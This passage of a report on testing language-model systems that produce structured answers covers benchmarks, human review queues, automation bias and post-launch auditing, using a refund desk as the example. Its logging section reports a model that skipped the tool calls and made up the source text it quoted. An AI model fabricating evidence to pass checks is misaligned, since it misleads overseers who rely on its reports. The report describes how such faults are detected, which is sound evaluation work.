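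A model can identify the likely cause and still overstate the evidence for it. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the reference cause in 84% of cases, yet 91% of its answers presented something as established that the evidence only suggested. Fine-tuning Qwen on 545 example investigations reduced its rate of overstatement from 97% to 35%. A second training stage rewarded the model only for correctly deciding whether to close a case or leave it open.

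| Model | Closes solved cases | Leaves undetermined cases open | Average of the two | Average within each source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 81.2% | 18.7% | 49.9% | 48.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 44.9% | 93.5% | 69.2% | 60.4% |
| After the second stage | 81.2% | 85.4% | 83.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 58.5% | 79.3% | 77.0% |
| Guessing from the source alone | 78.3% | 87.8% | 83.0% | 50.0% |

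*Based on 64 test cases, 23 of them solved.*

Fine-tuning alone made the model too cautious, and it left more than half the solved cases open. The overall average is misleading because a rule that uses only the agency that wrote the report does as well as the best model (last row). Most aviation and vehicle-defect cases in the dataset end undetermined, while the transport and chemical-safety boards usually find a cause. The within-source figures show that the trained model uses more than the agency's identity.

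A further test compared removing the evidence behind a conclusion with removing the same amount of other evidence. The fine-tuned model's closure rate fell 26 points more when the key evidence was missing. For Gemini, the difference was 7 points. The second training stage improved the decisions but weakened this dependence on the key evidence.

The labels for the server failures are much less reliable, because these cases have no official report. GPT-6 Sol, the model that produced the training examples, also decided which of these cases to label closed. When the researchers later had it investigate under the same conditions as the other models, it closed only 5 of the 39 test cases it had labeled closed. It had seen an additional diagnostic report when it made the labels, which may explain some of the reversal. Bi and colleagues left the server failures out of their main results, but they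 make up 239 of the 545 training cases. A refund desk that trains on labels from another model should repeat the labeling on a sample first, because a model can't learn a consistent standard for closing cases from labels that change.

### A review queue

Suppose that 100 of the desk's 1,000 answers are wrong. The triggers send 200 answers to reviewers, including 70 of the wrong ones, and the reviewers fix 56 of those 70.

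| | Answers | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted automatically | 800 | 30 | 30 |
| Escalated | 200 | 70 | 14 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 44 |

More than two-thirds of the remaining 44 errors never reached a reviewer. At the earlier prices, the reviews cost $800 and the errors $2,200, or $3,000 in total. Reviewing nothing would cost $5,000. Reviewing everything would cost the same even if the reviewers still fixed 80% of the errors, with $4,000 going to reviews and $1,000 to the 20 errors they missed.

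The desk should extend the queue as long as more than 10% of the answers in the next batch are wrong, since fixing 80% of those errors saves more than $4 per case. The current queue's 35% error rate isn't enough to decide this, because answers further down the list will be wrong less often.

A system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many of its cases need human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

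*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a case's place in the review queue should depend on the chance of an error, its impact, the resources a review takes and whether the reviewer can fix the problem. In the paper's own test, where reviewers could check a fifth of the cases, this ranking and a ranking by risk alone performed about the same on exposure to wrong answers. The principle still suits the silent ticket, which is certain to be doubtful but isn't worth a reviewer's time unless the reviewer can contact the customer.

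### Whether reviewers catch fluent errors

The queue example assumes that reviewers fix 80% of the errors they see. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary information, can make the real figure much lower.

The best direct evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The group's average includes the three cases with sound advice, so the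 drop on the three flawed cases was probably larger.

An earlier experiment with 27 radiologists found a far larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were correct, which may have built trust in the system.

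Not every study finds that physicians defer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined clinical notes from a trial with real patients and found no detectable difference between physicians who had a chatbot's assessments and those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the analysis didn't test whether the physicians would have noticed a wrong assessment.

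Reviewers are also poor judges of their own reliability. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants' confidence in their ability to check AI solutions exceeded their actual ability to spot wrong ones by 32.2 percentage points. So instead of asking its clerks how many errors they catch, a shop can add tickets with known mistakes to the queue and count how many the clerks correct.

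There is less evidence on workload. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described skimming summaries and approving an AI agent's commands without examining them, and they put finishing the task first when short of time. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that people judged news texts less accurately after about 30 items, but its 1,054 participants made only 2,318 judgments in total, so few can have reached 30. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no clear fatigue effect. The last two studies asked people to tell AI writing from human writing, which is a different skill from finding an unsupported fact.

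Better information on the review screen can help. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on ratings from three different language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped.

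The refund desk could similarly mark the quotation in the ticket and show the evidence gate's finding beside it. It could also have the clerk read the ticket before seeing the proposed decision, though none of these trials tested that. Better review would reduce errors and their cost. If the clerks fixed only half of the 70 wrong answers in the queue, 65 errors would remain instead of 44, at an extra cost of $1,050 for every 1,000 tickets.

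## Testing for valid answers that are unsupported

The review-queue example assumed that 100 of the desk's 1,000 answers were wrong and that the triggers caught 70 of them. A real desk has to measure these numbers, and it can't get them from its error logs, because an unsupported approval looks like any other approval. It needs test tickets with known right answers, including many where the right answer is to leave the case open.

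### Test tickets and scores

| Group | Example | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 25 days; a clerk notes that the item came back unopened | approve |
| Answerable | 25 days; the customer mentions opening the box | deny |
| Answerable despite a gap | 45 days; nothing about the seal | deny |
| Unanswerable | 25 days; nothing about the seal | insufficient evidence |
| Contradictory | 25 days; the customer denies opening the box, then describes opening it | insufficient evidence |
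| Answerable despite a contradiction | 25 days; a clerk confirms the seal; the customer gives two different colors for the item | approve |

The third and last groups catch a model that declines whenever anything is missing or inconsistent. An easy way to make an unanswerable ticket is to take an answerable one and delete the sentence that settles it. If the model gives the same answer to both, it probably isn't using that sentence. The test then has four steps:

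1. Two people label every ticket from the written policy, and settle their disagreements before anyone runs the model.
2. The desk runs the same tickets through each version of the system, adding one constraint at a time: free prose, a schema in the prompt, an enforced schema, the rule check, the evidence gate and escalation. The model, policy text and token limit stay the same.
3. Someone who doesn't know which version produced a reply reads the prose answers and the replies that broke the schema, and records the decision in each.
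4. The desk scores each version in five ways.

| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Validity | Replies that fit the schema, divided by all tickets |
| Support | Replies in which every stated fact follows from the ticket, divided by all tickets |
| Correctness | Decisions that match the label, in any format, divided by all tickets |
| False acceptance | Approvals the system would act on among tickets that should be denied or left open, divided by all such tickets |
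| Coverage | Tickets the system approves or denies by itself, divided by all tickets |

An answer can be correct but unsupported even when the label depends only on the ticket. On a 45-day return, "deny" is correct even if the model made up the detail that the box was unopened. The false acceptance score covers only approvals, and the desk should count wrong denials separately because they harm the customer rather than the shop. For single fields, it can also measure the fabrication and escape rates that Usman used in PhantomFill.

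Suppose that 40 of 100 test tickets should be approved, 30 denied and 30 left open. With invented results, a comparison might look like this:

| Score | Schema in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 80% | 100% |
| Support | 71% | 61% |
| Correctness | 74% | 68% |
| False acceptance | 15% (9 of 60) | 35% (21 of 60) |
| Coverage | 64% | 89% |

A dashboard that tracked only validity and coverage would show a clear improvement. But in this example, several of the invalid replies were prose explanations that the ticket didn't settle the matter, and enforcement replaced them with approvals. Ray's tests of small models showed a similar pattern.

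### Schema pass rate and value accuracy

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, April 2026) compared validity and correctness on a much larger scale. It has 5,000 extraction tasks from Wikipedia passages, 209 from document images and 115 from recorded meetings. All 21 models received the images and recordings as text transcripts, so their ability to process images or audio didn't affect their scores.

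A reply counts toward the JSON Pass Rate if it parses, has an object or list at the top level, and fits the schema. The main measure of correctness is

$$\text{Value Accuracy}=\frac{\text{reference fields whose value the model matched exactly}}{\text{all reference fields}}$$

Across all tasks combined, every model's value accuracy was 16 to 26 percentage points below its pass rate. On the Wikipedia tasks, GPT-5.4 passed almost every time but got 82.5% of the values right. The gap was far wider on meetings, where the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed 86.0% of the time and got 23.7% of the values right.

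Strict scoring explains part of this. "United States" scores zero if the reference answer is "American", and so does a list item in the wrong position. When Singh and colleagues gave partial credit for overlapping words, Gemini's score on meetings rose to 46.4%. Other answers were wrong, such as a target market of "25 to 35" when the meeting had specified 15 to 35 years.

Value accuracy also depends on validity, because a reply that breaks the schema gets zero for all its values. GPT-OSS-20B scored 69.3% on the Wikipedia tasks, about 13 points below GPT-5.4, but only 85.8% of its replies were valid. Dividing its score by that rate gives about 81% accuracy on valid replies, compared with 83% for GPT-5.4. Most of the gap came from replies that broke the schema, so a developer who planned to enforce the schema could underestimate GPT-OSS-20B from its published score.

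The same calculation helps with the benchmark's test of constrained decoding, which covered three models on the 115 meeting tasks. Both conditions included the schema in the prompt, but only one enforced it during decoding.

| Model | Pass rate | Value accuracy | Value accuracy among valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
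| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

*From prompt only to enforced. The last column is value accuracy divided by the pass rate, so it is approximate.*

Valid replies were about as accurate with enforcement as without it. Both Gemini models scored higher with enforcement, mainly because more of their replies counted as valid. GPT-5.4 passed less often under enforcement, and Singh and colleagues don't explain why. All three models ran at low or no reasoning effort, and the test is too small to rule out modest effects.

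### Invented and omitted values

An average over fields treats every error alike, although invented and omitted values cause different kinds of harm. Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026, both called *ExtractBench*, handle this differently. The one by Ferguson and colleagues, which includes a 369-field schema that every tested model failed, labels each error. It counts a hallucination when the model supplies a value for a field the document leaves blank, and an omission when the model leaves out a value the document contains. Its headline pass rate still combines all errors. In one domain, 90% of outputs were valid but the pass rate was 12.5%.

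The other benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*, comes from LlamaIndex, a company that sells extraction software (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026). It treats an absent field as null and gives credit for a null when the document has no value. In lists of records, extra entries lower precision and missing ones lower recall, so the two scores separate invention from omission. They don't separate the two for single fields, because an invented value and a missed one lower both scores equally.

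Scoring must give credit for correct nulls, since a model should leave a field empty when the source gives no value for it. But this credit can inflate scores on sparse forms. If 60 of a form's 100 fields are blank, a system that returns an empty object scores 60%. The refund desk should therefore report separate results for tickets that mention the seal and tickets that don't.

Omissions mattered most on long documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages but 27.9% on those over 50, mainly because it dropped whole records. On dense forms, the typical error was filling in fields that should have been left blank. LlamaIndex's own product came first with 95.6% overall, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The reference answers for real documents also started as values that several extraction systems agreed on, so a mistake they all made could have become a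 reference answer.

Zhang and colleagues also score grounding, or whether a system can point to the source of a value. A field counts only if the value is right and the system's box on the page overlaps enough with the correct one. The best system scored 84.9% for finding the right page but 46.4% for finding the right words. General-purpose models and coding agents scored zero because they returned no locations by default. The refund desk's quotations can be scored the same way if the people who label the tickets also mark the words that decide each case.

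### How an irrelevant citation escapes the count

In *EviBench*, Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 3,182 questions about products in shopping livestreams. They removed sources, reduced the visual evidence and edited product descriptions to contradict it. As a result, 668 questions require the model to abstain, while 1,720 can still be answered from incomplete evidence. Besides its answer, the model reports which sources it used and whether the evidence is complete, incomplete but sufficient, insufficient or conflicting.

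The benchmark's hallucination rate is

$$\text{HR}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\mathbf{1}[u_i\lor s_i\lor w_i]$$

Here $V$ is the set of schema-valid outputs. An output counts once if the model gives an answer or a value when it should abstain ($u$), cites a source that wasn't available ($s$), or gives a wrong value ($w$), even if more than one of these applies.

Because $s$ tests only whether the source was available, it can miss an irrelevant citation. A model could state the right fabric and cite a photo that doesn't show it without raising the rate. The quotation "returned on 28 March" passes the refund desk's existence check in the same way. Shan and colleagues catch some of these citations with a second score, which compares the cited sources with those the annotators accepted. But that score compares only whole sources, so it can't detect when a model cites the right photo for the wrong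 reason.

The rate also leaves out invalid outputs, including any that contain fabrications. Suppose 15 of 100 answers contain a fabrication and 10 of those 15 also break the schema. If the other 85 are valid, the rate is 5 out of 90, or 5.6%. Shan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of valid outputs alongside the rate.

| Model | Right option | Right evidence state | Abstains when it should | Abstains when it shouldn't | Hallucination rate |
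|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.8% | 38.5% | 97.0% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.1% | 76.6% | 96.6% | 20.2% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 59.4% | 93.3% | 22.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 76.1% | 26.4% | 22.6% | 27.2% | 28.0% |

Shan and colleagues emphasize that GPT-5.5 chose the right option far more often than it identified the state of the evidence. This gap is probably less serious than it sounds, because more than half the questions have incomplete but sufficient evidence, and a model that calls such evidence complete can still decide correctly. GPT-5.5's 97.0% abstention rate suggests that many of its mistakes were of this kind.

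Qwen3-Omni-30B abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, which is a more serious problem. An overall abstention rate would not show this.

### Correct data that a model changes on the way out

These tests all score what a model extracts. An agent can also retrieve the right data with a tool and then introduce errors while writing the reply. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (Hoang, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured this in an AI travel agent. The study used 50 queries with saved flight results and presented each in four ways, for 200 trials.

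In three conditions, the model rewrote the flight records as a Markdown table, as a block of JSON or under an enforced schema. It corrupted 11% to 13% of the fields in all three, with errors such as wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. Enforcing the schema made no clear difference on average, although only that version handled the largest results, at 1.5 times the latency. In the fourth condition, the software sent the flight records straight to the user's screen, which guaranteed 100% fidelity because the model never retyped them.

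A follow-up paper, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), covered 24 conversations in which the user kept filtering the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 45.7% of the follow-up answers completely right when it rewrote the table each time, and 92.3% when it only chose the filter and ordinary code applied it. When the model rewrote the table, accuracy fell from 83% for tables of 5 rows to 6% for tables of 100.

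In a related test of table size, 96 of the 99 failed answers contained real rows but the wrong set. In one case, the model listed 55 of 74 flights, then filtered that incomplete list when the user asked for afternoon departures. The scoring gives no credit if the number of rows is wrong. Giving partial credit for matching fields narrows the gap between the two versions from 46.6 to 15.5 points. The strict score is appropriate when the user would have wanted one of the missing flights.

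The follow-up also shows why a tester should check the answer key. On one group of questions, the rewriting version initially beat the other by 59% to 52%. Hoang then found three faults in the test and, after correcting them, reported 48% for the rewriting version and 100% for the other. The corrections may well be right, but Hoang works for the company that runs the faster system, and people are more likely to investigate a surprising loss than a welcome win. A refund desk should also recheck a random sample of the labels that favor its new version.

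The desk should copy dates and amounts from the order record into its message to the customer. The test should then compare the message the customer sees with that record, since checking only the JSON object would miss a later change.

### What zero errors in 27 cases establishes

In the billing test by Hölter and colleagues, 27 of the 36 bills should not have been approved, and two of the four models approved none of them under the full contract. This doesn't mean that their false acceptance rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no false acceptances in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

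$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 27 cases, the bound is about 10.5%. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. For larger tests, $3/n$ approximates the bound well.

| Cases without a false acceptance | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 19 | 14.6% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A single false acceptance in 27 raises the bound to 16.4%.

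The 10.5% bound is too favorable to the models because eight of the 27 bills don't test their judgment. Those eight break a catalog rule or have no applicable one, so ordinary code stops them whatever the model answers. Of the other 19, nine contain a contradiction and ten lack required information. Counting only these 19 raises the bound to 14.6%. Counting only the ten with missing information, which most closely match a ticket that doesn't mention the seal, raises it to 25.9%.

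The bound also assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use, as a random sample would. Hölter and colleagues' bills don't meet this condition, because a language model drafted them and the researchers selected them to test particular parts of the system. Their result shows that the contract can work, but it doesn't bound the error rate at a real billing office.

If the refund desk did have 27 representative tickets that shouldn't be approved, it could use the bound to calculate a maximum expected cost. Suppose a fifth of all tickets shouldn't be approved. A false acceptance rate of up to 10.5% would then mean up to 21 wrong refunds per 1,000 tickets, or $1,050 at $50 each.

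Running 27 tickets ten times gives 270 results, which help measure how much the model varies, but the sample is still only 27 tickets. Hoang handled this by calculating confidence intervals from whole conversations instead of single answers. When comparing two versions, the useful tickets are the ones where the results differ. If enforcing the schema changes six results and all six get worse, the chance of a split that uneven without a real effect is 1 in 32.

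### Rubrics used as gates

Some proposals replace specific tests with a general rubric. The Operationalized Integrity Principles, for example, would split an answer into claims, label each claim by type, such as empirical or predictive, and check it for faults such as false precision. Each type of fault has its own gate, and a serious failure blocks the answer from high-stakes use instead of lowering its score.

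A rejection that names the failed gate would be easier to review than an overall grade. But no test results support the proposal, and its author describes formal validation as future work. Most of the gates also require judgment, such as deciding whether a claim is too precise for its evidence, so two reviewers may disagree.

The nearest evidence is PolicyGuard's success with narrow true/false questions. This supports splitting up a specific written rule, but it offers little evidence that a general rubric for good reasoning would work. The proposal lists some reasonable ways it could fail, including answers becoming more hedged but no more correct. The refund desk could test for that by adding the rubric to its existing checks and running the same tickets. If false acceptance barely falls while coverage drops, the rubric is mainly making the system more cautious.

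### Logging and auditing after launch

A system can give correct answers even when the process meant to produce them has failed. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe a service at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts values from component datasheets. During testing, one Qwen model returned the right values without opening a datasheet and made up the source text. A structured-output setting had forced the reply into the answer format from the first token, so the model could not produce the token that starts a tool call. The answers passed the accuracy check, and only a log of tool calls revealed the problem. Searching the datasheet for the quoted text should also have caught it.

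Ye and Lin then wrote two rules that flag a run if the model never navigated the document, or navigated it but never used the search or table tools. The rules raised no flags on 207 sound extractions and caught all 50 planted faults. Catching the planted faults proves little, because each fault removed exactly the calls that the rules check for. In live use, the rules have checked 14 eligible jobs and flagged none, which is compatible with a flag rate of up to 19%. They also can't detect when a model opens the document and misreads it.

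For each refund ticket, the desk should keep:

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, prompt, schema, policy and decoding software | Which change caused a shift in results |
| The ticket exactly as the model received it | Whether the decision had support at the time |
| Every raw reply, including failed attempts | A model that first declined and then invented a value on a retry |
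| The reason the reply ended, and its length | Truncated replies and refusals |
| Tool calls and their results | An answer written without consulting the order record |
| Each check's result, and whether it ran | A rule check or evidence gate that has silently stopped working |
| Field values before and after the evidence gate | Whether the gate removes errors or correct answers |
| The final message and any reviewer's decision | Facts that changed on the way to the customer |

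These records contain customers' messages, so the desk also needs limits on who can read them and how long it keeps them.

The logs don't show which approvals were wrong, so someone has to reread a random sample of approved tickets. The sample should come from approvals that passed every check, because reviewers already see the flagged ones. If 59 random approvals are all supported, the desk can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of those approvals are unsupported. This percentage differs from the test's false acceptance rate, which covers only tickets that shouldn't be approved. A smaller sample of tickets left open will show how often the system withholds refunds that customers have already justified.

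The desk should rerun the full test whenever it changes the model, prompt, schema or decoding software. It should also rerun the test on a schedule, because a provider may change its service without notice. Fan gave this explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.6's lower scores in a repeated test. The desk should turn each false acceptance found in an audit into a new test ticket and pair it with a version that contains the missing fact. It should keep some tickets away from the people who adjust the prompt, or the scores will gradually reflect how well those people know the test.
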